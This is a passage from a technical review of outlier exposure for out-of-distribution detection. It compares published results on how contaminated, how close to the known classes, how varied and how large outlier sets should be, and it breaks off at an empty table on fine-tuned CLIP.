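The full series grows without limit as p approaches 0, but the shortened one levels off. Shortening the series multiplies each class's contribution to the logit gradient by 1 − (1 − p)^t, which is close to 1 when p is sizeable and close to 0 when p is tiny. Suppose there are ten classes and t is 20. If a familiar image has probability 0.999 for one class, the full series pushes its top logit down with a strength of 0.899, and the shortened series with a strength of about 0.002. For an outlier with 0.55 on one class and 0.05 on each of the others, the push falls only from 0.45 to 0.27.

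To test the method, Fukuda and Aizawa used half of CIFAR's training images as labelled data and mixed the other half into TI-300K. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images missed, averaged over six test collections. WOODS (Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier method for mixed pools.

| Familiar images in the pool | CIFAR-10: OE | CIFAR-10: WOODS | CIFAR-10: Taylor | CIFAR-100: OE | CIFAR-100: WOODS | CIFAR-100: Taylor |
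|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28.06 | 17.77 | 11.38 | 82.28 | 65.92 | 61.29 |
| 90% | 16.76 | 11.89 | 8.67 | 78.01 | 59.87 | 50.85 |
| 50% | 6.63 | 5.80 | 5.22 | 57.78 | 47.96 | 42.83 |
| 25% | 5.21 | 4.80 | 4.91 | 52.54 | 46.25 | 42.65 |
| 10% | 4.57 | 4.56 | 4.46 | 50.54 | 45.45 | 42.08 |
| 0% | 4.31 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 50.14 | 47.75 | 41.48 |

Training without any outliers gave miss rates of 33.35% on CIFAR-10 and 74.67% on CIFAR-100, so on CIFAR-100, OE with heavy contamination did worse than using no outliers at all. But the results at 10% and 0% contamination are nearly the same, even for plain OE. Contamination of 2% therefore probably does little harm if it is spread evenly over the classes and outliers are drawn at random from the pool.

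The new loss also beats OE by almost nine points on CIFAR-100 when the pool is clean, so tolerance of the added images cannot explain all of its advantage.

The method's drawback for mining is that the loss also ignores unfamiliar images that the classifier confidently gets wrong, because they produce the same probabilities as familiar ones. These are the mistakes that OE most needs to correct. Fukuda and Aizawa suspect this is why their loss combined poorly with a method that generates difficult outliers. The best t also varies with the dataset and the pool. On CIFAR-10 it was 20 with a pool that was 90% familiar and 30 with one that was half familiar, while on CIFAR-100 it was 300, the largest value they tried. Choosing t requires validation outliers that don't too closely resemble either the pool or the final test data.

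### Giveaway cues

Hendrycks and colleagues encountered giveaway cues in their text experiments, where the outliers came from Wikipedia. For a model that reads one character at a time, they converted the Wikipedia text to lowercase and deleted every character that never occurs in the ID text. Otherwise, a single unusual character could have marked a passage as an outlier. They found that preprocessing the outliers to resemble the ID text improved detection significantly. They explained that a network may otherwise use easy cues to satisfy the training objective in an unintended way, which makes it a weaker detector.

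In images, the cue may be resolution, compression, colour processing or framing. Rafiee and colleagues shrank their outliers to the size of the ID images before any other transformation, so that the network couldn't use resolution to tell the two apart. Tiny ImageNet's images are cropped to the object, so Hendrycks and colleagues cropped the unfamiliar ImageNet images in a test set the same way where they could.

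A detector that relies on such cues may also reject familiar things that merely look different. Li and colleagues found that OE lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed. They attribute the drop to training the model to be uncertain on a diverse outlier set. Superficial differences between that set and the ID data could have contributed, though their experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

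A weak classifier can show whether a pool contains giveaway cues. The builder runs equal numbers of ID and pool images through the full preprocessing pipeline and reduces each one to a few numbers that say little about content: the mean and spread of each colour channel, the amount of fine detail, the share of pure black or white pixels, and the size of the brightness jumps at the edges of 8 × 8 blocks, where JPEG compression leaves traces. For text, the numbers can include length, punctuation and the share of capital letters. The builder then trains a logistic regression on half the data to separate the two sources and tests it on the other half. An AUROC near 0.5 is reassuring, but one above 0.9 suggests a strong cue, and the features with the largest weights are the first to check.

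Values in between are harder to interpret because content affects these numbers too. Photographs of ships, for example, contain a lot of blue. The familiar images already removed from the pool help separate the effect of source from that of content. If the weak classifier can tell the pool's dogs from the ID dogs, the difference must lie mostly in the source. The same images can be used to test the finished detector. If it gives the pool's dogs much higher OOD scores than the ID dogs, it is probably reacting to where the pictures came from. The benchmark used by Peng and colleagues includes this check, since it counts a known class as familiar whichever collection the image comes from. This may partly explain why OE did so badly on it.

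Taking the outliers from the same collection as the ID data removes most of these cues, but the remaining task is hard. When Shen and colleagues drew both from ImageNet, even a model trained with their RecOE loss missed 63.57% of unfamiliar images, and its AUROC was lower than OE's (80.78% against 85.78%). If the collections are separate, identical preprocessing may not be enough, because earlier compression leaves traces that resaving may not hide. It's better to start from the original files where they exist, and to run the weak classifier again after any change.

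## Deciding how close the outliers should be to the familiar classes

A clean pool still contains very different outliers. For a classifier of cats and dogs, some will show foxes or wolves, and others will show bridges or bowls of soup. A builder can favour either kind, and researchers have argued for both.

The argument for near outliers is that they produce a tighter boundary. Suppose all familiar images score between −1 and 1 on a feature the classifier has learned. If every outlier scores above 10, any cutoff between 1 and 10 separates the two sets, so an unfamiliar image that scores 3 may pass as familiar. Outliers that score 2 would rule out most of those cutoffs. Chen and colleagues reason this way when they mine for outliers near the decision boundary.

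The argument for far and varied outliers is that near ones may differ from the familiar images in only a few ways. A classifier could learn to reject foxes and wolves by face shape and coat colour without learning to react to static noise or a page of text. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) argues for variety on the grounds that no auxiliary set can represent every unfamiliar input.

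The evidence is hard to interpret because outliers that are close to the familiar classes may also be close to the test outliers. If the familiar classes are dogs and the test outliers are wolves, foxes may be good training outliers because they look like wolves rather than because they look like dogs. A builder who doesn't know which outliers the system will encounter can control only the distance to the familiar classes.

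### Three ways to measure distance

Distance in a **label hierarchy** is the easiest measure to compute. In WordNet, "dog" and "cat" are four steps apart and share the ancestor "carnivore", while "dog" and "truck" share an ancestor only near the top of the hierarchy. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used WordNet to build TIN-597, an outlier set for CIFAR. The set consists of the 800 standard ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, minus 203 that were related to CIFAR's classes. The hierarchy needs no trained model, but it reflects only the labeled object and ignores the rest of the image.

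**Distance in a feature space** depends on what a network has learned. The builder passes both sets of images through the network, records the list of numbers it produces for each image just before the final layer, and uses these lists to measure how far each outlier is from the nearest familiar image. *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2023) summarises these distances with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any image in one set to its nearest neighbour in the other. A single odd image can determine that value, so an average over images is probably safer for comparing pools.

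**Similarity under a vision-language model** such as CLIP uses a space that contains both images and text. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) uses one to find words that describe outliers, and gives each word this score:

λ₁ × (similarity to outlier images) + λ₂ × (similarity to familiar images) + λ₃ × (similarity to the prompts for the familiar classes)

Here λ₁ is positive and the other two weights are negative, so the best words lie close to the outliers and far from the familiar classes. Someone building an outlier dataset could rank the images in a pool in much the same way, by their average similarity to the images and names of the familiar classes.

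These measures often disagree. "Sea" and "ship" are far apart in WordNet, but when Kim and colleagues showed photographs of the sea to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it classified them as ships with an average confidence of about 0.6. It classified mountains as airplanes with an average confidence of about 0.4. In both cases the unfamiliar image shares a background with the familiar class.

A classifier's features can also miss a difference that is obvious to a person. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and a detector based on feature distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. The network's training had not required it to tell cats from dogs. Measured by these features, a dog would be a very near outlier, perhaps indistinguishable from a cat, while a model trained on a wider range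 of images would easily separate the two.

Comparing classes by their names can mislead when a name has more than one meaning. Li and colleagues compared CIFAR-100 classes using BERT, a language model that turns words into vectors, and counted "mouse" as closer to their familiar classes, keyboard and porcupine, than to their outliers. CIFAR-100's mouse is the animal, but a language model given only the word might place it near "keyboard" because "mouse" can also mean the computer device. Describing the class in a short phrase should help.

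The labels "near" and "far" have several definitions. The first version of *OpenOOD* defined near OOD as a change in content alone, and far OOD as a change in both content and visual style. Zhang and colleagues group the CIFAR tests by content, but they found this ambiguous for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they grouped those tests by how badly existing detectors did on them. Near OOD is therefore harder by definition on ImageNet.

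Outliers can be hard to detect even when their content is far from the familiar classes. Striped patterns look nothing like any ImageNet object, yet Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores did no better than chance on them. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports an overlap in content of about 60% between Places, a collection of scenes, and the familiar ImageNet classes. Of the six detectors it compares, the one that scored highest on Places scored lowest on a hand-picked collection with almost no overlap. A detector can apparently do well on Places partly by rejecting images it should accept.

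The label hierarchy is a good way to start sorting candidate outliers because the builder can inspect and correct it. The classifier's confidence then shows which distant labels it mistakes for known classes. For example, a photograph of empty sea is a useful outlier for a ship classifier, even though it is far from ships in the hierarchy.

### The 2018 evidence

Hendrycks and colleagues found that outliers need not resemble the test images. Training on natural photographs helped their house-number classifier reject icons, emojis and letters photographed in the street. For the letters, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 6.4% to 0.1%. Letters are close to digits, and photographs of scenes are close to neither, so this is good evidence that far outliers can sometimes tighten the boundary around the familiar classes too.

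Hendrycks and colleagues saw the same with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where training on Tiny Images raised the AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged images that are really unfamiliar as the detector catches more of the unfamiliar ones. They tested with one unfamiliar image for every five familiar ones, so random scoring would give about 17%.

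However, both experiments were fairly easy. The house-number classifier already had an average AUROC of 98.0% before training on any outliers. Digits look much alike, and a classifier can separate them from photographs with a simple rule that also excludes emojis and noise. Ten classes of animals and vehicles are less uniform, so the result may not hold for them.

Preprocessing helped in the text experiments, but it removed only superficial cues and left the subject matter unchanged, so its benefit doesn't show that near outliers work better.

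A further test used online hard example mining to give more weight to difficult outliers. This improved detection of the hardest anomalies, but the classifier became slightly worse at detecting noise and other inputs without realistic local detail. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that a detector doesn't necessarily learn everything it needs from hard or close outliers. This is one of the cleaner comparisons because the pool of outliers stayed the same, but the weighting also concentrated training on fewer kinds of image. The poorer detection of noise could therefore be due to this loss of variety as much as to the outliers being closer to the familiar classes.

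### Near and far results in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues ran OE with one fixed outlier set for each task and reported near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers were TIN-597. The near-OOD test sets were Tiny ImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset, and the far-OOD test sets were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-200, a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, the outliers were the other 800 standard classes.

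The table shows AUROC in percent. The column for the best method without outliers leaves out methods that only change the data augmentation.

| Known classes | Test images | Softmax confidence, no outliers | Best method without outliers | OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03 | 92.68 | 94.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73 | 96.74 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27 | 81.05 | 88.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76 | 88.40 | 81.41 |
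| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34 | 83.69 | 84.84 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13 | 94.49 | 89.02 |

OE beat every method that used no outliers on the near tests but lost to at least one of them on the far tests. On ImageNet-200, its far detection was slightly worse than that of plain softmax confidence. The near results have held up fairly well. In June 2026, Wizwand's *near ood detection*, a web page that collects published scores, still listed OE's 94.82 as the best score for CIFAR-10, though a newer method, RankOOD, led on ImageNet-200 with 85.3.

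Zhang and colleagues suggest that outliers help mainly when they resemble the test images, so everyday objects may not owe their success on near OOD to lying close to the familiar classes. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet share no categories, but both come from ImageNet. The near score for CIFAR-100 is an average over Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so a score of 88.30 could result from almost perfect detection of Tiny ImageNet with no improvement on CIFAR-10.

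The outliers stay the same for each classifier, so their number and variety don't change between the near and far tests. But the test images differ in style as well as content, and the comparison doesn't show what effect different outliers would have had.

Li and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with TIN-597. Detection improved on most of the tests with new classes but not on MNIST, which they attribute to handwritten digits looking so little like natural photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues had more success with digits and noise. With Tiny Images as the pool, their CIFAR-10 classifier's false alarm rate fell from 28.8% to 4.8% on house numbers and from 14.4% to 0.7% on random noise. The greater variety of Tiny Images could explain the difference, since it was collected through web searches for 75,000 nouns, while TIN-597 covers 597 ImageNet classes. But the networks, training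 schedules and digit collections also differed.

### Does closeness to the test images explain the gains?

Several other studies are relevant to Zhang and colleagues' explanation. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared outliers and test images in feature space and found that the two overlapped on the standard small benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute much of OE's success there to this overlap. OE struggled on larger benchmarks, and they found it difficult to collect outliers that reflect all the ways an image can differ from ImageNet.

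Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with a reject class. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice. This is an extreme case because it used only two kinds of outlier, and a lack of variety would produce the same failure.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) tested this more directly by removing the overlap. ChatGPT proposed 90 kinds of outlier object for a driving system, and 20 of these occurred in the test sets. Removing those 20 lowered performance by at most 1.5 percentage points, while removing 20 others that did not occur in the tests lowered it by less than 1 point. Because both versions lost the same number of categories, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect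 of shared categories, which was small. Similar categories remained in training, though, and training on horses, for example, may be enough for a detector to recognize cows as outliers.

*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) kept training and test outliers further apart. On sensor readings and other time series, it used far outliers in training when testing on near ones, and vice versa. On single-variable series, training with far outliers raised near-OOD AUROC only from 93.94% to 94.11% and reduced the share of near-OOD series missed from 12.91% to 12.56%. The pool size changed between the two arrangements, and the training loss differs from standard OE, but such a small gain is what one would expect if far outliers teach a detector little about near ones.

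How closely the outliers resemble the test images seems to matter a good deal, but the two need not share categories. Published near-OOD gains may therefore not carry over to a system whose unfamiliar inputs come from other sources.

### Outliers that keep the familiar background

Kim and colleagues made outliers very close to the familiar classes by editing the familiar images. Their method, KIRBY, uses a class activation map to find the parts of an image that most influence the classifier's answer. It erases those parts and fills the hole with colours from the surrounding area, so a photograph of a ship becomes a photograph of sea. A small separate network then learns to tell the originals from the edited copies, while the classifier stays unchanged. During training, KIRBY replaces half of the edited images with enlarged crops from the region furthest from the filled area.

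Each step brought the outliers closer to the familiar images and improved detection. STL-10 is a set of larger photographs, also with ten classes.

| Outliers in KIRBY | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: AUROC | STL-10: distance | STL-10: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object erased | 74.48 | 95.30 | 395.24 | 84.28 |
| Hole filled in | 64.15 | 96.33 | 345.10 | 87.76 |
| Crops added | 55.00 | 97.03 | 282.16 | 89.50 |

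The source and the number of original images stay the same from row to row, but distance isn't the only thing that changes. An unfilled hole is an obvious sign that an image is an outlier. When Kim and colleagues erased random patches instead of the object, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was still 95.16%, even though many of those "outliers" must have shown most of a familiar object, so the network was probably learning to spot the hole. Filling the hole removes this cue, and adding crops increases variety, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from closer content.

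KIRBY's results do weigh against the idea that near outliers are useful only for near OOD. The six test sets covered house numbers, textures and four collections of scenes, all far from CIFAR's classes. On CIFAR-100, the better version of KIRBY reached an average AUROC of 93.11%, compared with 84.60% for OE with Tiny Images. On CIFAR-10, OE was slightly ahead, at 98.34% against 97.82%. The two methods also differed in the number and variety of outliers, the loss and the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nearness. Tiny Images was also a poor pool for CIFAR-100, as the large improvements from switching to ImageNet-RC showed.

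### Familiar classes and outliers from the same collection

Peng and colleagues argue that a detector tends to overfit differences in style between the familiar data and the outliers. Taking both from one collection should avoid those differences. Shen and colleagues tried this with 100 ImageNet-1K classes as the familiar data and 800 others as outliers. The test images came from four other collections, covering species, textures and scenes.

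| Method | Unfamiliar images missed (FPR95) | AUROC | Accuracy on familiar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 69.17 | 85.78 | 77.26 |
| RecOE | 63.57 | 80.78 | 78.90 |

RecOE learns one set of feature directions for the familiar images and another for the outliers, then scores a new image by which set reconstructs it better. In this test it missed fewer unfamiliar images than OE at the usual threshold, but it separated familiar from unfamiliar images less well overall. One possible reason is that both sets of directions now describe ImageNet photographs. A texture may fit neither set, and comparing the two reconstructions would then give little information about whether the image is familiar.

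The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance. When all 1,000 classes were familiar and the outliers came from ImageNet-21K-P, OE missed 61.94% and had an AUROC of 81.58%. Moving to a single source made one measure worse and the other better, but it also cut the familiar classes from 1,000 to 100 and the outlier classes from about 11,000 to 800. A fair comparison would require training the same 100-class network on equal numbers of images and classes from each source.

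Shen and colleagues also split their full ImageNet-1K results into far and near OOD. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images missed. The first two methods are scores that need no outliers, and the other three train on ImageNet-21K-P.

| Method | Trains on outliers | Far | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 27.93 | 71.16 |
| KPCA | No | 29.66 | 67.85 |
| PFS | Yes | 52.23 | 68.16 |
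| VPC | Yes | 49.75 | 63.25 |
| RecOE | Yes | 31.46 | 41.18 |

As in OpenOOD, outliers helped more with near inputs than with far ones. But the near results may overstate the benefit. Zhang and colleagues chose not to train with outliers on ImageNet-1K because they could hardly find any that didn't overlap with the test images. One of their near test sets, SSB-hard, comes from ImageNet-21K itself. If Shen and colleagues' near tests include it, their outliers may have included some of the test categories.

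### Choosing by what the system will meet

None of these experiments changes the distance to the familiar classes while holding everything else constant, so any advice has to be tentative.

If the system will mostly meet inputs that resemble its known classes, such as new diseases in a leaf classifier, the best outliers are probably neighbouring categories photographed in the same way. A general pool may not be enough. *BootOOD* (2025) warns that even carefully chosen outliers can miss the fine distinctions that near-OOD detection depends on. Neighbouring categories also carry the greatest risk of contamination, so they need the most careful inspection. The builder should keep a few of these categories out of training to check that the detector can recognise outliers from categories it has not seen.

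**Far inputs.** If the likely problem is a blocked lens, a scanned document or a picture uploaded by mistake, a broad random sample is a better choice. It should include some drawings, text and noise, since photographs alone may not teach a classifier to reject them. Methods that need no outlier pool are also worth trying, because such methods did best on the far tests of both Zhang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues. The best methods in Zhang and colleagues' tests were special ways of training the classifier, and the best in Shen and colleagues' was a score computed from an ordinary classifier.

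When the builder doesn't know what inputs to expect, a mixture of near and random outliers is the safest choice. The 2018 weighting test suggests that emphasising hard outliers reduces performance on far inputs only slightly, as long as the rest of the pool stays in training. No study here establishes the best proportions, so equal shares are a reasonable start. The builder can then train three versions, on near outliers, random outliers and the mixture, with the same number of images and categories in each.

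Near and far validation images need separate scores, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) points out that the test sets common in outlier exposure research are mostly far OOD, while near OOD matters more in safety-critical uses. If the three versions perform about equally well on far inputs, the one with the best near score is the best choice.

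## Deciding how many outliers and how many kinds to use

The "size" of an outlier set can mean the number of images in the pool, the number the classifier trains on, or the number of kinds of content the images show. POEM's pool, for example, held about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, but the classifier trained on only 50,000 of them per epoch. A builder can change each quantity separately, but many published comparisons change two at once.

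### How many kinds of content

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes. The average AUPR was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes barely helped.

They attribute the improvement to diversity, but each CIFAR-100 class also adds 500 training images. Going from ten classes to 30 raised the number of outliers from 5,000 to 15,000, so the gain of 6.6 points could come as much from the extra images as from the extra kinds. A cleaner test would keep the total at 5,000 and compare 500 images from each of ten classes with 50 from each of 100.

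The reverse experiment is better evidence that having many outliers is not enough. A CIFAR-100 classifier trained with CIFAR-10 as its outliers hardly improved on one trained without any. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only ten classes. Low variety may not be the only reason for the small improvement, since CIFAR-100 is a harder task and some of its classes, such as buses and pickup trucks, look much like CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks.

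Hendrycks and colleagues also found that 50,000 examples from Tiny Images worked almost as well as the roughly 800,000 they often used. With the larger number, the AUPR on CIFAR-10 was 90.5%. With the full CIFAR-100 training set, which also has 50,000 images, it apparently stayed close to 85%. For the same number of images, Tiny Images, which was built from 75,000 nouns, therefore seems to have been about five points better than CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. This comparison is rough because the two averages may cover different test collections.

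Jiang and colleagues tested variety while holding the number of outliers constant. They sorted TI-300K into six clusters of similar images and trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with two equally large outlier subsets, one from a single cluster and one spread evenly over all six. The spread-out subset gave a much lower FPR95, which led them to design DOS to select outliers from many clusters. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* supports variety with a generalisation bound, but builders still have to find by experiment how many kinds are enough.

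### Kinds of outlier video

The most detailed comparison of outlier kinds comes from video. In *What Can We Learn from Harry Potter?*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on UCF101, a collection of videos of 101 human actions, with up to four kinds of outliers: abnormal events (such as crimes), unintentional actions, science-fiction trailers and animation. They kept the total number of outliers constant. The test videos came from two other action collections (HMDB51 and MiT-v2), from computer-generated scenes of people and from stage performances.

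The table shows AUROC in percent for some of the combinations.

| Outlier videos | HMDB51 | MiT-v2 | Computer-generated | Stage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.85 | 64.94 | 75.50 | 61.80 | 66.52 |
| Abnormal, sci-fi | 65.50 | 63.89 | 64.54 | 69.89 | 65.96 |
| Abnormal, unintentional | 65.77 | 73.46 | 83.28 | 56.26 | 69.69 |
| Animation, sci-fi | 66.03 | 65.35 | 65.95 | 91.18 | 72.13 |
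| Animation, unintentional | 68.09 | 75.30 | 82.94 | 73.34 | 74.92 |
| All four kinds | 69.43 | 74.01 | 82.03 | 74.62 | 75.02 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that using more kinds of outliers makes detection better and steadier. On MiT-v2, for instance, the average AUROC was 66.5% with one kind, 70.0% with two and 74.0% with all four. But most of that rise comes from one kind, unintentional actions, which reached 74.4% alone. Every pair that included them scored at least 73.4%, while no other pair scored above 67.3%. Larger mixtures did better on average largely because they were more likely to include these videos.

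Using several kinds of outliers is still safer for a builder who doesn't know which kind will be useful. Animation and science fiction outliers did very well on stage performances, but on computer-generated people they did almost ten points worse than training without outliers. Using all four kinds together was never the best choice for any test collection, but it beat training without outliers on every one.

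Three of the four kinds have only about 1,100 clips each, which weakens the control for number. If the constant total was larger than 1,100 clips, a run with one of those kinds had to repeat clips, so adding kinds also added new videos.

The number of labels can be a poor measure of variety. Sun and colleagues also tried outliers from Diving48, which has 48 classes of competitive dive with nearly the same content, and the average AUROC fell to 64.87%. Outliers from Kinetics-400, which still had about 300 everyday actions after they removed the overlapping ones, raised it to 72.61%.

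Sun and colleagues measure variety without labels by passing the videos through a network, reducing the features to a few dimensions and dividing that space into cells. They then compute the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_N log p_N)

where p_i is the share of videos in cell i. If all the videos fall into one cell, H is 0. If they spread evenly over four cells, H is ln 4, or about 1.39. A builder could compare image pools in the same way, using the same network, the same cells and equal numbers of images from each pool.

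### How many images to train on

Ming and colleagues tested whether using more random outliers per epoch helps a classifier. They trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with the energy margin loss and tripled the number of outliers drawn from the same pool, ImageNet-RC. The share of unfamiliar images missed went from 19.25% to 19.19%, AUROC rose from 96.68% to 97.18%, and training time increased from 5.0 to 8.9 hours. With POEM, which chooses its outliers, the share missed was 15.14% at the original number of outliers, and training took 10.3 hours.

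The result is good evidence against training on more outliers per epoch, but it provides little evidence about the value of new images. If each epoch draws a fresh random sample of 50,000, then 100 epochs make five million draws from a pool of about 1.2 million. Training then uses roughly 98% of the pool at least once, so tripling the sample mostly repeats images.

A sensible default is to use as many outliers as labelled images in each epoch, as Ming et al., Jiang et al. and Sun et al. do. A classifier that is only fine-tuned for a few epochs will see far fewer different outliers, so a larger sample might help more.

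### How large the pool should be

When Ming and colleagues halved POEM's outlier pool for CIFAR-10, AUROC fell only from 99.40% to 99.29%, but the share of unfamiliar images missed at a working threshold rose by two thirds, from 2.54% to 4.23%. The increase is about three times the standard deviation between runs with the full pool (0.56 points), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Their description of POEM as insensitive to pool size therefore fits its AUROC but not its error rate.

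Even so, halving the pool hurt POEM far less than switching to TI-300K did. This is another reason to doubt that size explains the poor results with TI-300K, although the two tests used different known classes.

Jiang and colleagues varied the pool size for five methods in their test with ten known ImageNet classes and the other 990 as outliers. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method missed. NTOM is ATOM without the training on deliberately altered images, and it picks the outliers that are hardest for the current model.

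| Method | 25% of pool | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE, random outliers | 26.12 | 24.2 | 22.18 | 23.78 |
| Energy margin, random outliers | 32.45 | 30.61 | 29.87 | 36.52 |
| Reject class, random outliers | 26.12 | 29.87 | 29.87 | 28.48 |
| Reject class, hardest outliers (NTOM) | 66.21 | 60.62 | 55.99 | 52.55 |
| DOS | 21.97 | 21.56 | 21.03 | 20.71 |

None of the methods that use random outliers improved steadily as the pool grew. OE did best with three quarters of the pool, the reject class did best with one quarter, and the energy margin did worst with all of it. NTOM gained 13.7 points, perhaps because a larger pool offers more kinds of hard outliers, but it still missed more than twice as many images as OE.

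DOS improved by 1.26 points with a pool four times as large. Its standard deviation over three runs was 0.77 points. If every figure for DOS is an average of three such runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.63 points, so the gain is only about two standard errors.

Small differences between the other methods deserve even less weight, because some of the figures look like copying errors. The value 26.12 appears for two methods when they use a quarter of the pool, and 29.87 appears three times.

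All of these pools are also large. A quarter of the 990 classes is about 320,000 images, while the ten known classes have only about 13,000 labelled images in total. If Jiang and colleagues removed images at random, even the smallest pool kept about 320 images of every class. The experiment therefore suggests that a builder with hundreds of thousands of varied images does not need to look for more, but it did not test pools of only a few hundred images.

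### Working with only a few outliers

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, studied much smaller outlier sets, down to a single image. Their task was anomaly detection, which treats all familiar images as one "normal" class, without finer labels. They took each class of a dataset in turn as the normal one and tested whether the detector could tell it from the other classes. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from Tiny Images, and for ImageNet-30 (a set of 30 ImageNet classes), they came from ImageNet-22K with the 1,000 standard classes removed.

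They compared two ways of training. One was an ordinary binary classifier that separates normal images from outliers. The other, hypersphere classification (HSC), trains a network to place normal images close to a central point and outliers further away. If d² is an image's squared distance from the centre, the losses are:

- for a normal image, d²
- for an outlier, −log(1 − exp(−d²))

An outlier with a d² of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.35, while one with a d² of 3 has a loss of about 0.05. The OOD score is d². HSC pulls normal images together even when it has few outliers, whereas a binary classifier learns the boundary only from the contrast between normal images and outliers.

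The previous best method on ImageNet-30 used no outliers and had an AUROC of 91.6%. The binary classifier beat it with about 256 random outliers and reached 97.7% with the full pool. HSC was better when outliers were very scarce, but the binary classifier overtook it with about eight outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet-30.

Liznerski and colleagues then looked for the best and worst single outlier for each class. With the best one, HSC averaged an AUROC of 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% on ten of the ImageNet classes, about as good as with 32 random outliers. The binary classifier averaged 69.9% and 75.5%. With the worst outlier, its AUROC on the ImageNet classes was 26.3%, far below chance.

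A builder can't reproduce the best result, because the search measured each candidate's performance on the test images. The search does show how much the choice of outliers matters when there are few of them. Images with colours like those of the normal class were more common among the worst choices, so near outliers may be a poor first choice when only a few are available.

The figure of 256 probably doesn't carry over to a classifier with many known classes. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the task and treated all classes but one as normal, both methods needed more outliers to do well. That setup is closer to ordinary outlier exposure, where the normal images also cover many kinds of content. They also found that detection generally improved with more outlier classes, though a single class already did fairly well.

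Adding more outliers doesn't help if they have little to do with the problem. On MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects, the number of ImageNet outliers made almost no difference, because photographs of cats and trucks don't teach a detector what a damaged screw looks like. With the full pool, HSC scored about 70% and the binary classifier 66%, while the best specialised method scored about 99%.

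A more recent study on text shows how performance grows with the number of outliers. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) built a detector for a language model that summarises BBC news articles. The language model stays fixed, and the detector learns which parts of the model's internal representation to examine instead of averaging over the whole text. Its loss for outliers has the same form as HSC's. They trained the detector on 100,000 familiar articles and varied the number of outliers, which were passages of general web text, from zero to 10,000.

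AP-OOD missed an average of 4.67% of unfamiliar texts across four test collections without outliers, and 0.11% with 10,000. Most of the gain came from other news articles, which were the hardest to tell from the familiar texts. The miss rate on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail fell from 12.88% to 0.05%. On Reddit posts and casual dialogues, AP-OOD already missed almost nothing without outliers, and two simpler methods were nearly perfect with only eight.

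The number of outliers needed therefore depends on the hardest inputs the system will meet. Hofmann and colleagues also used a validation set of web text to choose the detector's settings, even for the version trained without outliers, so someone with no outliers at all might not match the 4.67%.

### Outliers for pretrained models

A large pretrained model may need fewer outliers or none, because it has already been trained on a wide range of content. Liznerski and colleagues tested this with CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Their detector compares an image with two descriptions: "a photo of a [normal class]" and "a photo of something". The OOD score is the softmax probability of the second description. This method needs no further training images. They then fine-tuned CLIP on normal images and outliers, using the same score.

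| Dataset | AUROC without training | AUROC with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-30 | 99.88 | 99.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| Bird species | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Textures | 90.2 | 94.6 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 89.0 | 94.7 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 59.0 | 96.0 |

Fine-tuning CLIP added almost nothing on ordinary ImageNet photographs but helped a great deal on handwritten digits, where CLIP had been only slightly better than chance. The outliers for the digits were handwritten letters, which are much more similar to digits than random photographs are. But the outliers may not explain the whole gain, because fine-tuning also gave CLIP its first normal training images.

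CLIP's training data may have included the kinds of images that the tests treated as unfamiliar. Liznerski and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that CLIP's developers removed overlapping images in their own tests and found little change on average.

In a test closer to standard outlier exposure, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ten ImageNet classes. The table compares the percentage of unfamiliar images that this model missed with the results for a network trained from scratch.

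| Method | Trains on outliers | From scratch | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
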